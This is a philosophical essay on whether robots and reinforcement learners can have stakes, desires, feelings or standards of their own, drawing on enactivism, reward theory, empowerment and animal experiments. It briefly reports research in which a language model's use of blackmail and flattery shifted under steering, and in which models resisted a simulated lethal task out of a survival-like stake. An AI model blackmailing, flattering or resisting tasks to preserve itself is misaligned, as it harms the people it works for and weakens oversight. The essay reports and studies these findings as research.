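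Timothy Schroeder, building on Dretske, argued that the brain's dopamine-releasing system is the common cause of the effects people associate with desire, such as action and pleasure, and that its output is a learning signal. He concluded that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. Pober illustrates the idea with an example from Schroeder and his co-author Nomy Arpaly. Juan, a novice dancer, takes a matching step back and his partner smiles. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, he desired the smile or something it signifies, such as his partner's approval. Radioman gets no such signal, so he has no such desire. The theory's main strength is that it explains why desires go with action without reducing desire to action.

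If robot A represents docking, it desires to dock, because docking drives its learning. Robot B desires that its number be near 100, and robot C desires that its gauge read near 100. Robot D, the only one of the four that enactivists would take seriously, desires nothing unless it also learns from reward.

On Schroeder's theory, A and B differ in what they want. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Three Faces of Desire*, a review of his 2004 book, explains that he considers the desire for food merely instrumental. The eater unconsciously wants to be at the setpoints for blood sugar, salt and so on, and wants this for its own sake. Similarly, B and C would want to dock only as a means, while A wants it for its own sake. The reviewer finds Schroeder's account of eating a stretch, since a hungry child who reaches for a roll surely wants the roll. *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017) separates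 hunger from desire more sharply. It classifies hunger as a basic drive, partly because drives and desires affect action differently in experiments on incentive learning. In these experiments, a change in a rat's hunger often alters how hard it works for a food only after it has eaten that food in its new state. If this classification is right, B's deficit is at best something like hunger, and the value B has learned to put on the dock is a better candidate for a desire.

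Reward-based accounts of desire also differ on when a desire begins. The brain's reward system tracks both expected and received reward, and learns from the difference. Arpaly and Schroeder locate desires in the part that registers received reward, while Pober locates them in the part that predicts it. In Pober's example, Marge finds the thought of frog legs disgusting, tries them out of politeness and loves them. Before the first bite, she was already disposed to find the taste rewarding, but she hardly seems to have wanted it. Robot A is in the same position before training. Its code already makes docking a reward, but it doesn't yet predict any reward from the dock, so on Pober's account it acquires the desire only through training.

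Butlin asks the more basic question of which learning machines are agents. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, received the correct label after each answer, and its answers had no effect on which picture came next. DQN, which learned to play Atari video games, received only the change in its score as feedback, and its moves affected what it saw next, so it had to learn to make moves that raised its score later. Butlin argues that only DQN's kind of learning produces agents, because only this kind leads a system to act in a certain way on account of the action's consequences. Robots A, B and C all qualify, and would still qualify if an engineer switched off their learning after training. A robot trained to copy recordings of A's movements would not qualify, even if it docked just as reliably. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin adds that learners that use a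 model of their environment to search ahead may reasonably count as acting for reasons.

Many people still find it hard to believe that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, wants to win. *Desire homuncularism*, a conference abstract that develops a late idea of Daniel Dennett's, tries to explain why. A company that replaces an employee goes on seeking profit as before, but when a volunteer club gains or loses a member, its goals shift, because they come from the members' own motives. The abstract proposes that real caring is like the club's and requires parts that care in simpler ways. The club is also harder to fool. Someone can satisfy a company's profit motive by altering a spreadsheet, but would have to fool each of the club's members. Robots A and B resemble the company, since a technician can give them everything they pursue by editing one number. A defender of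 the reward theory can reply that drugs act on the human reward system in much the same way, and nobody infers from this that people don't want things. This reply seems right as far as it goes, because being easy to fool makes a desire fragile without showing that it was never a desire.

A stranger consequence is that a creature could desire sunny days without ever enjoying the sun, disliking the clouds or being moved to do anything about either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that accepting this means putting research ahead of the ordinary idea of desire, as we can put chemistry ahead of ordinary ideas about a substance. That may be right, but it then becomes less obvious that satisfying a desire benefits the creature that has it.

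### Feeling

The philosopher Peter Singer holds that only a being that can suffer or enjoy things has interests. He gives the example of a schoolboy kicking a stone along a road. Nothing anyone does to the stone can affect its welfare, but a mouse has an interest in not being kicked, because it would suffer. The view is persuasive because pain seems bad in itself. It can matter to whoever is in pain even if it doesn't shorten a life, frustrate a plan or interfere with a function.

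Damasio and the neuroscientist Anil Seth connect feeling to the regulation of the body. For Damasio, hunger, thirst, pain and well-being are experiences of the body's own condition. Much regulation is automatic, but no reflex can find food in an unfamiliar place. Hunger motivates an animal to search in whatever way the place allows until the feeling stops. Seth starts from the theory that perception is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. In his view, emotions and moods are the brain's guesses about signals from inside the body. These guesses serve more to control the body than to describe it, because the brain has to keep quantities such as blood oxygen within the limits for survival. Seth thinks this is why a mood has no shape or location but makes things seem to be going well or badly.

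If they are right, a system must regulate a body to feel anything, but regulating a body isn't enough. A patient under general anaesthetic still regulates blood sugar, and an awake person's kidneys adjust the salt in the blood without any sensation. Something else must distinguish the regulation an animal feels from the regulation it doesn't.

In the slides for a talk, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin disputes the claim that only self-maintaining systems can have experiences that feel good or bad. He notes that animals have such experiences about external events, including those connected with reproduction. He also argues that what a system experiences depends on what goes on inside it, and that a non-living system could replicate the internal processes behind these experiences. Seth could reply that those processes include a pounding heart and a surge of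 hormones, so a machine without a living body could copy only some of them.

Leaving consciousness aside, Butlin describes such an experience as a state that picks out an action, situation or thing and motivates the system to continue or stop it, or to seek or avoid it. A reward signal often fails this test. In simple training methods, the reward arrives after the network has processed its input, and only adjusts the network's connections for next time. It doesn't affect how the network processed that input, so it can't be how the situation felt. AlphaGo's ratings of possible board positions come closer to passing, because they affect which move it makes. Robot B's deficit also affects what B does next. But a rating of places could do the same in robot A, so this test doesn't favour homeostatic variables as such.

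Even a state that passes the test may involve no feeling. *Pleasure and Desire* argues that pleasure can be unconscious, as with the reward signals the gut sends to the brain when it detects sugar and fat. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, discusses an experiment in which researchers altered representations of emotion concepts inside the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. This changed how often the model used blackmail or flattery. Zare takes the result to show that the representations affect the model's behavior, but not that the model feels anything.

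By this standard, nothing matters to robots A, B and C unless they feel, and B's number and C's battery give us little reason to think they do. Robot D would meet the bodily condition set by Damasio and Seth, but it might regulate itself entirely without feeling, as kidneys do.

The main challenge is the view that getting what one wants is good for one, whether or not one ever finds out. If a father wants his daughter to thrive abroad, her ruin seems bad for him even if he never hears of it. *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness* (Mogensen 2024) argues that if fulfilled desires are good for whoever has them, there are good reasons to think that things can go well or badly for some beings with no capacity for consciousness. One reply restricts which desires count. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* explains that many desire theorists already count only "genuine" desires, and deny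 that giving in to certain compulsions does anyone good. If a genuine desire must be connected to experience, unfeeling systems have no desires that count. But this reply needs an independent reason for requiring that connection. Otherwise it merely restates the claim that feeling is necessary.

### Stakes defined by behaviour

For some purposes, researchers need a definition of stakes that doesn't depend on a theory of feeling. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) examines whether groups of language models develop norms of their own. Members of a group can maintain a norm only if they can reward and punish one another, so each must have something that the others can affect. The paper therefore defines a stake by behavior alone. An agent has a stake in something if a change in it, or a threat to it, makes the agent act differently.

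The definition has the advantage that researchers can test it by intervening on animals, people and machines without understanding what goes on inside them. It also requires more than words, so if an agent apologizes whenever others punish it but then carries on as before, the punishment isn't acting on a stake.

Anagnou and Salge apply it to a simulation by Masumori and Ikegami, who told language models that they would die if their energy fell below zero. When a task required crossing a lethal zone, several models, including GPT-4o, complied only 33% of the time. Their "energy" was a number in a simulated world, much like robot B's. Anagnou and Salge credit the models with a survival-like stake, probably picked up from human writing in which death is bad. But they also say that language models "are not creatures of need" and have no stake in their own continuation. The two statements are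 consistent because the first is only about how the models act.

All four robots have stakes in this sense. If someone blocks A's usual route and it finds another way to the dock, it has a stake in docking. But a thermostat that turns on the heating when someone opens a window also has a stake in the room's temperature, and Radioman has one in the radios. Critics of designed variables therefore find the definition too easy to satisfy. Froese and Ziemke objected that the robot's "thirst" input stood for thirst only to an observer, and this definition requires only what an observer can see.

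The definition can also pick out the wrong thing. Suppose a technician locks C's gauge at 100 while the battery drains. C stays away from the dock, so under the definition it has a stake in the reading but apparently none in the charge that keeps it running. The falling charge does slow C's motors, but counting that as a change in behaviour would also give a car a stake in its petrol.

Anagnou and Salge can accept all this. They do not claim that agents with such stakes have motivations, and they leave the question of what underlies a stake to a second stage of research. A problem arises only if someone treats such a stake, by itself, as evidence that something matters to the machine.

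The table compares the verdicts of all seven positions on the four robots.

| Position | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C | Robot D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No difference in kind | Maximizes reward | Same as A | Same as A, with other consequences for its actions | Same as A, if it learns from reward |
| Enactivism | No stakes | No stakes | No stakes, though it needs its battery | Stakes possible, if it also regulates itself adaptively |
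| Engineered vulnerability | No stakes | No stakes, unless its number affects its machinery | Stakes possible | Stakes possible |
| Selection history | Has a purpose: docking | Has a purpose: a number near 100 | Has a purpose: a number near 100, or charge once it learns from its own gauge | Has purposes, unless it formed by chance |
| Desire and agency | Wants to dock | Wants its number near 100 | Wants its gauge near 100 | Wants something only if it learns from reward |
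| Feeling | Nothing matters unless it feels | Nothing matters unless it feels | Nothing matters unless it feels | Nothing matters unless it feels, but it meets the bodily condition |
| Behaviour | Stake in docking | Stake in its number | Stake in its gauge reading | Stake in whatever it acts to protect |

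## Whether a standard set by a designer or by evolution can be the agent's own

No animal chose its own body temperature or decided that sugar should taste good. If an agent's own standards must be ones it chose, animals have none. Yet many people conclude that the number 100 in robot B's code is the designer's standard and not the robot's, just because somebody wrote it there.

### What makes a standard external

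A reinforcement learner evaluates its own behaviour. The objection to designed standards is that its "evaluation criteria remain externally defined through the reward function", as Rafiee and Sutton put it. They also consider methods that leave less to the designer. Some agents earn reward for learning progress, meaning improvement in how well they predict or control their surroundings, and others construct new goals from their own experience. Rafiee and Sutton think these agents come closer to setting their own standards but still lack autonomy in the enactivist sense, since someone decided that learning progress should count.

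"External" could refer to where the reward originates. By convention, the computation of reward counts as outside the agent wherever it happens, because an agent that could change its reward at will could give itself the maximum and do nothing.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) divide a learner's environment into an external part, the world outside the skin, and an internal part, which includes the muscles and the systems that generate reward signals. All of an animal's reward signals come from the internal part. The part of a rat that learns and decides therefore receives its rewards from elsewhere in the rat, much as a robot's learning program receives them from elsewhere in the robot. Where the reward arises gives no reason to call the robot's standard foreign and the rat's its own, so that objection has to rest on who or what set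 the standard.

### Evolution as a search for reward functions

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed an evolutionary answer to the question in their title, and the 2010 paper tests it with two searches, one inside the other. In the inner search, an agent with a fixed reward function learns how to behave during its lifetime. In the outer search, which stands for evolution, many reward functions compete. The winner is the one whose agents achieve the highest average fitness:

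$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h}\,[F(h)]$$

P is the range of environments an agent might find itself in, h is the history of one agent's life in environment E with reward function r, and F(h) is the fitness of that life. The agent learns only from r and never receives F.

In one experiment, the agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two of the four corners. A closed box held food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. Fitness was the number of meals. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave a large reward for having just eaten, but it also penalized opening a box less than other hungry states, with a reward of −0.01 instead of −0.05. Agents with this function spent the first half of their lives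 opening empty boxes, so they had already learned how to get food when it appeared.

In another experiment, the agent was a bird that looked for a worm at the ends of three corridors and could see it only when standing on the same square. After each meal, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. Over 10,000 steps, an agent rewarded only for eating caught about one worm, because it planned as if food would be where it had found food before, and got stuck. An agent that moved at random caught about 60. The best reward function weighted eating at 0.147 and doing things the agent had not done recently at 0.989, and agents with this function caught about 409.

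Rewarding the agents for exactly what the outer search measured therefore worked badly. With short lives and poor information, they did better when rewarded for something that tended to lead to meals. Singh and colleagues argue that in animals, too, rewarded activities merely predict evolutionary success, though sex is more directly related to it than childhood play is. They conclude that no sharp line separates intrinsic rewards, such as those for play, from extrinsic ones, such as those for food. This undercuts the hope that a reward for curiosity would be more the agent's own than a reward for docking, since the outer search installed the tastes for novelty and for worms in the same way.

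Keramati and Gutkin extend the point to homeostasis by treating the setpoint and the two exponents in their drive formula as free parameters that evolution adjusts. On this account, an animal's setpoint and robot B's have similar origins. In each case, a process the agent didn't control selected a value because of its effects, and the agent then learned to maintain it.

The first of two obvious objections to the comparison is that evolution has no designer, whereas Singh and colleagues wrote F themselves. But an experiment doesn't need a written score. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), reward functions evolve in a population of simulated agents that are born and die. Rewards for movement were smaller when food was scarcer or when it moved from time to time, and too much food stopped rewards from evolving. Rewards for poor or poisonous food were also less stable than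 those for normal food. Nobody chose these values, but few people would say that this makes them the agents' own in a way that robot B's 100 isn't.

A designer has a purpose for the robot, whereas evolution has none for the rat, but this difference seems to matter less than it first appears. Shepherds bred sheepdogs to herd because herding was useful to shepherds. The urge to herd is still the dog's own, and it persists in dogs kept in flats, where it is of no use to a shepherd.

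### Animals also learn from proxies

Experiments that separate reward from bodily need further support the comparison. In 1969 the ethologist David McFarland trained two groups of thirsty animals to peck a green key for water, which they drank in the normal way. He then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth for one group and the same amount through a tube into the stomach for the other. Keramati and Gutkin report that both groups stopped pecking the green key. The first group soon switched to the yellow key, then pecked more slowly as its thirst passed. The second group never switched, although the yellow key would have relieved its thirst just as well.

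Water in the stomach still quenched thirst. When McFarland varied how much of the water went to the mouth and how much to the stomach, the animals stopped pecking after the same total amount. So what the animals learned to do depended on water reaching the mouth, but they stopped based on how much water their bodies actually contained.

Keramati and Gutkin explain this by separating the effect that an animal estimates from taste and other sensations in the mouth from the effect that actually follows. The reward depends on the estimated effect, but the internal state changes by the actual one. Suppose that the drive is the squared deviation, the deficit is 10, and a normal portion supplies 5 units:

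| What the animal receives | Estimated gain | Actual gain | Reward | Deficit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food by mouth | 5 | 5 | 75 | 5 |
| Food straight into the stomach | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Saccharin by mouth | 5 | 0 | 75 | 10 |

The middle row fits the finding that food injected into a vein, and in some experiments food put into the stomach, doesn't reward an animal even though it reduces the deficit. The last row fits the appeal of saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. Because the deficit stays at 10, the next mouthful of saccharin is worth another 75 points, at least until the animal revises its estimate. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their proof that collecting reward is equivalent to staying near the setpoint holds only as long as the estimates are right on average.

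Keramati and Gutkin also simulated agents that began 50 units below their setpoint. Agents with ordinary food settled at the setpoint. Agents with very tasty food of the same nutritional content ate more and settled above it, and agents that could choose between the two foods preferred the tasty one. Keramati and Gutkin caused these results by adding a bonus for tasty food, which works much like a raised setpoint. The simulation is therefore weaker evidence than McFarland's experiment, because it shows what such a bonus would do but not whether animals have one.

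### What the gut can teach

Animals do not learn only from taste. *Garvin L. Holman and Post-Oral Flavor Preference Conditioning* (Sclafani, 2016) reviews a 1968 study that supports both sides. Garvin Holman found that rats would press a bar for food delivered to the stomach only if they also felt something in the mouth or throat. Earlier researchers had reported that food in the stomach was enough, but they had used a refrigerated diet and a tube that ran through the nose, so each delivery cooled the rat's throat. With warm food, rats were much less likely to press. The few that did feed themselves this way licked and gnawed the bar as if they were eating it, and when Holman used a bar that retracted, rats didn't press for the food at all.

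But Holman also gave hungry rats a flavoured saccharin solution followed by eggnog infused into the stomach, and on other days a different flavour followed by water. When he later offered both flavours without any infusion, the rats took about 65% of their drink from the flavour paired with eggnog, though only for the first 20 minutes, so food in the stomach had changed how much they valued a taste. Sclafani and a colleague later found a 96% preference in rats that always had plenty to eat, so the effect doesn't require a deficit.

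Research on mice has since shown that the gut can do more than adjust the value of a taste. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* (2022) explains that mice without sweet receptors still develop a strong preference for sugar. Artificial sweeteners activate the same tongue receptors as sugar, but they don't activate the gut's sugar circuit or create this preference. In *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* (2013), two groups of mice that couldn't taste sweetness preferred the side of the cage where they had previously found sugar rather than a sweetener, with preferences of 70% and 79%. In mice that also lacked a certain type of neuron, the preference was at chance, 50%.

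Mice will work for sugar they can't taste. According to *Learning of food preferences* (2021), they press a lever for sugar delivered to the stomach, and press less after surgeons cut a branch of the vagus nerve, which connects the gut to the brain. This is better evidence than earlier experiments in which mice licked a dry spout for the same kind of infusion, because, as Sclafani notes, Holman would have said that licking supplies a sensation in the mouth. *The gut-brain vagal axis governs mesolimbic dopamine dynamics and reward events* (2026) measured dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward learning, while a palatable solution entered the stomach. Dopamine rose only in mice with an intact vagus nerve. An equal volume of water had no effect, so stretching the stomach did not cause the rise.

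McFarland's result for water needs a similar qualification. In *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states* (2022), mice learned to prefer one fluid to another solely because it rehydrated them better, an effect that takes tens of minutes. They didn't learn the preference when researchers silenced certain dopamine neurons after the mice drank.

However, the gut doesn't necessarily detect the body's needs directly. Sclafani describes hungry mice that learned to prefer a flavour paired with a glucose-like substance that the body can't use for energy. They didn't learn to prefer a flavour paired with fructose, which does supply energy. The likely reason is that a molecule in the intestine binds glucose and the glucose-like substance but not fructose. The gut, like the tongue, can therefore respond to a substance that doesn't meet the body's needs.

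Signals from further along the digestive process seem harder to trigger with an imitation. In *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing* (2018), mice greatly preferred flavours paired with real glucose to flavours paired with the imitation. Only real glucose raised dopamine when it entered the vein that runs from the gut to the liver. This result also limits the claim that nutrients in the blood aren't rewarding, although *Intravascular Food Reward* (2011) notes conflicting evidence about whether sugar has to touch the wall of the intestine to have its effect.

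A rat therefore checks a meal several times, from the tongue to the liver, and can revise its estimate of the food's worth at each stage. Robot B makes no such checks, because the program raises its number at the dock. But each of the rat's checks still relies on a proxy signal. The experiments support the comparison between animals and robots in the respect that matters here, because animals also learn from signals that they didn't choose and that can be wrong.

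### The standard by which saccharin is a mistake

Enactivists can accept these findings and still ask what makes the signals wrong. A hungry rat with nothing but saccharin gets plenty of reward and starves. Evolution explains why rats like sweet things, but we can see what has gone wrong for this rat without knowing that history, because its cells are running out of fuel. On the enactivist view, an organism's present self-production, rather than the past that gave it its signals, sets the standard those signals can fail to meet.

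This also explains why evolved limits could count as externally imposed in Di Paolo's simulated robots but not in animals. In those robots, only the rule that changed the connections between neurons depended on the neurons staying in range. A cell without fuel dies because of how it works. Natural selection shaped the cell, but anything built the same way would die at the same point, whatever its ancestry.

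The enactivist standard also differs from functions that come from a history of selection. The two give the same result for the starving rat but can differ for an overfed rat, for which saccharin may be better than sugar. If the function of sweet taste is to detect sugar, saccharin fools the overfed rat too. By the standard of self-production, however, the rat's taste has led it to the safer drink. Contraception similarly defeats an evolved function without threatening anybody's survival, and people who use it hardly seem to be failing by a standard of their own.

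But using self-production as the standard has odd implications for reproduction. Pacific salmon stop eating when they return to their rivers, and they die soon after they spawn. If the only standard is whether an urge helps keep the fish alive, the urge to swim upstream is a worse mistake than a taste for saccharin. An enactivist could accept this, or could argue that a salmon's standards extend beyond its own survival. The second option is more plausible, but it requires a standard other than present self-production, and reproductive success is the obvious candidate.

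### Whether robots B and C can be mistaken

Suppose robot B has a faulty switch that registers every bump into a wall as docking. B learns to bump into walls and works as well as before, just as it would if a programmer made its number rise beside the window. We can call this a mistake only because the designer meant the number to rise at the dock, so B has no standard apart from its signal and its designer's intentions.

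If robot C has the same fault, its gauge adds charge to the reading at every bump. C also learns to bump into walls, but its battery drains, its motors weaken and its processor stops. The behaviour that the false reading caused has then made itself impossible, and this would happen whatever the designer intended. C is in much the same position as the rat with the saccharin, because its signal can misrepresent its condition, with consequences for the system that relies on the signal.

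C therefore has a second standard of a sort that B lacks, even though they may run the same program. An enactivist will object that the rat dies while C only stops, so C's standard concerns its operation rather than its existence. The objection is fair, but an enactivist who makes it concedes that the standard isn't simply whatever the designer wrote.

The rat also has the advantage that it can sometimes discover its mistake. Once C's gauge wrongly reads 100, its drive is zero and it has no incentive to look for the dock. An engineer could program C to lower its estimate of the charge when its wheels turn slowly while the gauge reads 100, and to compute the reward from the new estimate. Wheel speed is also only a proxy for charge, since a worn bearing would slow the wheels too. But C would then be correcting one fallible signal with another, as the rat does when signals from its gut correct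 those from its tongue. An engineer would have designed C's correction, whereas evolution produced the rat's, but that difference is no reason to say that only the rat's correction is its own.

### Empowerment: a standard without a chosen quantity

Charge, sugar and water are all particular quantities that a designer or evolution had to pick. Guckelsberger and Salge (2016), in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, look for a standard that doesn't name any such quantity. They propose empowerment, the measure of an agent's influence that Christov-Moore and colleagues also use. Its general definition, which covers worlds with chance, is

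$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(S_{t+1}; A_t)$$

where I is the mutual information between an action and the next sensor reading, meaning how many bits the reading reveals about which action the agent took. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could mix its possible actions in state s. For example, a robot that can go left or right, and can tell where it ends up, has an empowerment of 1 bit. If its wheels slip and send it the wrong way one time in ten, the figure falls to about 0.53 bits. If they do so half the time, it is 0. It is also 0 if the wheels work but the robot can't sense where it is.

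Guckelsberger and Salge argue that empowerment is "sufficiently intrinsic" to satisfy Froese and Ziemke. An agent can calculate it from its own sensors and actuators and an understanding of how its actions affect what it senses. The calculation involves no task and doesn't depend on what the sensor readings mean. In an earlier simulation by Guckelsberger and Daniel Polani, agents that maximized empowerment kept themselves alive even when energy was very scarce.

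Empowerment captures a difference between the robots that a drive function misses. Suppose robot C can reach eight rooms with a full battery and only two with a low one. Its empowerment is 3 bits when the battery is full and 1 bit when it is low, so if C maximizes empowerment and looks far enough ahead, it will keep itself charged, even though nobody gave it a setpoint or told it to value charge. Robot B can reach the same rooms whatever its number is. If B maximized empowerment, it would have no reason to keep the number at 100. At most, if it could sense the number, it would treat it as one more thing it could change. This is a good answer to the objection of arbitrariness, because the robot values a variable only if that variable affects what the robot can do.

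Empowerment can also rank situations without a scale of damage. Guckelsberger and Salge imagine an agent on a narrow bridge in a strong wind. The agent is either intact on the bridge or has fallen off and been destroyed. Standing near the edge is still worse than standing in the middle, because a gust is more likely to leave the agent unable to act. They conclude that adaptivity as Di Paolo defined it is extremely useful for sense-making but not strictly necessary.

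A designer still has to decide what counts as a sensor and an action, how finely to distinguish them, and how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose robot C is in front of a screen on which it can display any of 1,024 patterns. If it looks one step ahead, the screen gives it 10 bits of empowerment, far more than the eight rooms do, so it will stay there until its battery is flat. If it looks further ahead than its battery will last, it will leave in time to recharge. The definition of empowerment doesn't specify how far ahead to look, so the designer's choice determines whether the robot keeps running.

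Guckelsberger and Salge propose zero empowerment as an alternative definition of death, by which they mean that the system can't recover by itself. Battery charge is an unreliable sign of whether a robot can act, because a robot can be fully charged and still be off, whereas switching it off always reduces its empowerment to zero. But a patient under general anaesthetic can't influence anything either, and wakes up when the drug wears off, so the definition works only if the calculation covers a period that extends past the moment of waking. Robots are also a problem for the definition because, as Guckelsberger and Salge acknowledge, switching off most current robots does little harm, and only later decay would destroy them.

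They also argue that an agent that keeps its empowerment above zero preserves its ability to keep doing so. They compare this loop to autopoiesis and conclude that any such system has organizational closure, the general form of self-production that enactivists require. This conclusion is too broad, because Robot A, on its overhead cable, has some influence all day on what it senses but doesn't produce or repair any of its parts.

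They admit that maximizing empowerment can't by itself give an agent a precarious existence, and that they haven't shown that such an agent would produce its own boundary. Their more careful claim is that if an agent already had a precarious existence, empowerment would indicate which features of the world mattered to the agent's continued existence, and its concern for them would be genuine.

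## Whether needing something to survive makes it good for the system

Enactivists argue that because a bacterium needs sugar to go on existing, sugar is good for the bacterium. Guckelsberger and Salge also move directly from need to value when they suggest that an agent with a precarious existence would have genuine concern for whatever its existence depends on.

A candle flame casts doubt on the idea that needing something to survive makes it good for the system. The flame keeps itself hot enough to burn, vaporizes the wax that feeds it, and drives a current of air that brings in oxygen and carries off waste gases. A hurricane also sustains itself. Moist air rises from a warm sea, and its vapour condenses into rain, which releases heat. The heat makes the air rise faster, and the winds that rush in below pick up more moisture. Few people think that wax is good for a flame or that reaching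 land is a misfortune for a hurricane, even though the flame goes out without wax and the hurricane dies without warm water. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, point out that nobody says a flame values oxygen because oxygen keeps it burning.

An enactivist could accept that wax is good for a candle flame in the same sense that sugar is good for a bacterium. But that sense is too weak to show that the flame or the bacterium has anything to lose. The pilot light in an old gas boiler heats a sensor, which generates a small current that holds open the valve supplying the pilot light's gas. If the candle flame has something to lose, so does the pilot light. Most defenders of the step from need to good therefore look for a condition that organisms meet and flames don't.

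### Conditions that a flame fails

The philosopher Mark Bickhard distinguishes self-maintenance from recursive self-maintenance. A candle flame maintains itself, but in only one way, so when the wax runs low it keeps burning the same way until it goes out. A recursively self-maintaining system can change what it does when conditions change, which preserves its ability to maintain itself, as bacteria do when they swim up a sugar gradient. *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, by Christensen and Bickhard, offers an alternative to explaining functions by a history of selection.

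Robot C also meets Bickhard's condition, if staying in operation counts as maintaining itself, because it can explore while its battery is full and head for the dock when the battery is low. Excluding C would require a stricter condition.

Supporters of the organizational approach, a school of theoretical biology, look for a difference between organisms and other self-maintaining systems in how organisms produce their own parts. In an early version, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) argued that a self-maintaining system has goals and norms because it must behave in certain ways or cease to exist. They included flames and hurricanes, denying only that the parts of a flame have functions. In their view, a part has a function only if the system produces several distinct parts that help maintain it in different ways. All the reactions in a flame contribute to one overall pattern. In a cell,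 by contrast, the membrane keeps substances concentrated enough to react, while DNA serves as a template for proteins, which decay quickly and need constant replacement.

This version explains why a heart has a function and a wisp of burning vapour doesn't, but the flame remains a counterexample because it still has a norm that wax helps it to meet. Moreno and Mossio's later book, *Biological Autonomy* (2015), sets a stricter condition, closure of constraints, which is the mutual dependence Nave uses to distinguish organisms from the electricity grid's control centre. A constraint only needs to stay unchanged during the process it channels. An enzyme, for example, comes out of a reaction intact, although it will decay later.

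In a cell, enzymes build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes and their raw materials together. DNA provides the template for the enzymes, and enzymes repair the DNA. If one of these fails for long enough, the others fail too. A flame depends on a wick to channel the melted wax, but a candle maker supplied the wick, and the flame chars it instead of repairing it. On Moreno and Mossio's account, the flame contributes only one constraint, its own overall pattern, and one constraint can't form a network.

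The contrast depends partly on how one divides a system into parts. Someone could divide the burning candle into a hot zone, an updraught and a pool of melted wax. The hot zone melts the wax and drives the updraught, the pool supplies fuel to the hot zone, and the updraught supplies oxygen. Each of the three depends on another and helps maintain another. To exclude the candle, an organizational theorist would have to explain why an enzyme counts as a constraint but a pool of wax that lasts for hours doesn't, even though the enzyme may last no longer.

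Bich, who helped develop the closure approach, concedes in *Organisational teleology 2.0* (2024) that closure alone is a poor test of which systems are purposive. He and Mossio had argued in 2017 that closure makes a system purposive, but left it somewhat open whether whirlpools and similar patterns qualify. Some ecosystems might qualify as well. Bich now also requires regulatory control, in which special constraints respond to the state of the system or its surroundings and adjust what other constraints do. A cell has this kind of control and a flame does not. The cell makes ATP, the molecule that carries its energy, only when its supply is low, and certain enzymes switch other enzymes on and off in response to signals.

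Bich uses regulation to distinguish between serving a purpose, having one, and pursuing one. A feedback mechanism on its own only serves a purpose. An organism has a purpose because its activity maintains the conditions it needs to exist, and it pursues that purpose because it adjusts its activity to suit its circumstances. Together, closure and regulation distinguish a cell fairly well from a flame and from robot C, which regulates its charge but produces none of its parts.

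### What a necessary condition proves

A condition that separates cells from flames might still have nothing to do with value. In an early argument, Mossio and colleagues say that a self-maintaining system must behave in a certain way because otherwise it would cease to exist. This "must" describes what the system needs in order to continue, just as the weather must stay cold for a snowman to last. The requirement becomes a norm only if the system ought to continue, or if continuing is better for it than stopping. Closure explains how a cell keeps itself in existence, but it doesn't make continuing better than stopping.

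Drawing on the philosopher Peter Hacker, García-Valdecasas (2021) similarly objects in *On the naturalisation of teleology* that one thing may be necessary for another without existing for its sake. Hearts are necessary for circulation and also for heart attacks, but only circulation is their function. García-Valdecasas argues that the difference lies in who benefits, and that organizational theorists assume closure has a beneficiary but never show it.

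His example is a set of molecules in which A speeds up the production of B, B of C, and C of A. The set grows, but no molecule in it gains anything, since the new As are different molecules from the old ones. The set doesn't benefit either, because it is an abstraction.

He also argues that self-organizing systems, unlike living things, use up the conditions that sustain them. A candle flame burns through its wax, and a hurricane stirs up cold water that weakens it. The contrast is less sharp than he suggests. Yeast in a sealed jar of grape juice eats the sugar and produces alcohol until it can no longer live there.

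García-Valdecasas prefers a theory by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, in which two self-organizing processes keep each other from running to exhaustion. Deacon's model is a hypothetical particle called an autogen, which contains catalysts that help produce one another. A by-product of their reactions assembles itself into a shell. The shell tends to form where the reactions are fastest, so it encloses the catalysts and stops them before they use up their raw materials. If the shell breaks where fresh materials are available, the reactions start again and build a new shell, or sometimes more than one.

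García-Valdecasas identifies the particle that these processes keep intact as the missing beneficiary. The model explains well what gets preserved, but it doesn't explain why preservation benefits the particle, just as closure didn't explain why it benefits the cell. A sealed autogen is also inert and can stay that way until something breaks it open, much as robot C can rest until somebody charges it. Enactivists who say that C has nothing to lose because it merely rests would have to say the same of the autogen.

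Sachs (2022), in *Naturalized Teleology*, is more favourable to the organizational approach, which he compares with cybernetics. Both explain purpose by circular causes. An organism's circular activity maintains its own structure, whereas the information circulating in a guided torpedo does nothing to maintain the torpedo's structure, which somebody else built. Sachs concludes that Jonas was right about torpedoes but wrong to think that no circular causes could account for how an organism both depends on its surroundings and is independent of them. The organizational approach therefore improves on cybernetics, but Sachs admits in a footnote that it isn't clear how adding constraints explains the difference between organisms and flames. In another footnote, he allows that the approach may identify the kind of causes on which purpose rests without explaining how purpose emerges from them.

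Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "naturalizing" purpose. Theorists may want to show that biologists need the concept of purpose to explain organisms, or that organisms really have purposes. *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, a defence of the organizational approach, draws this distinction and holds that the approach can do both. It discusses a normal chick and a malformed one that can't survive. The laws of physics account equally well for both, so a biologist who wants to distinguish them needs some further standard. That is a good reason to use the concept of viability, but not yet a reason to think that viability is good for the chick rather than just what biologists want to explain.

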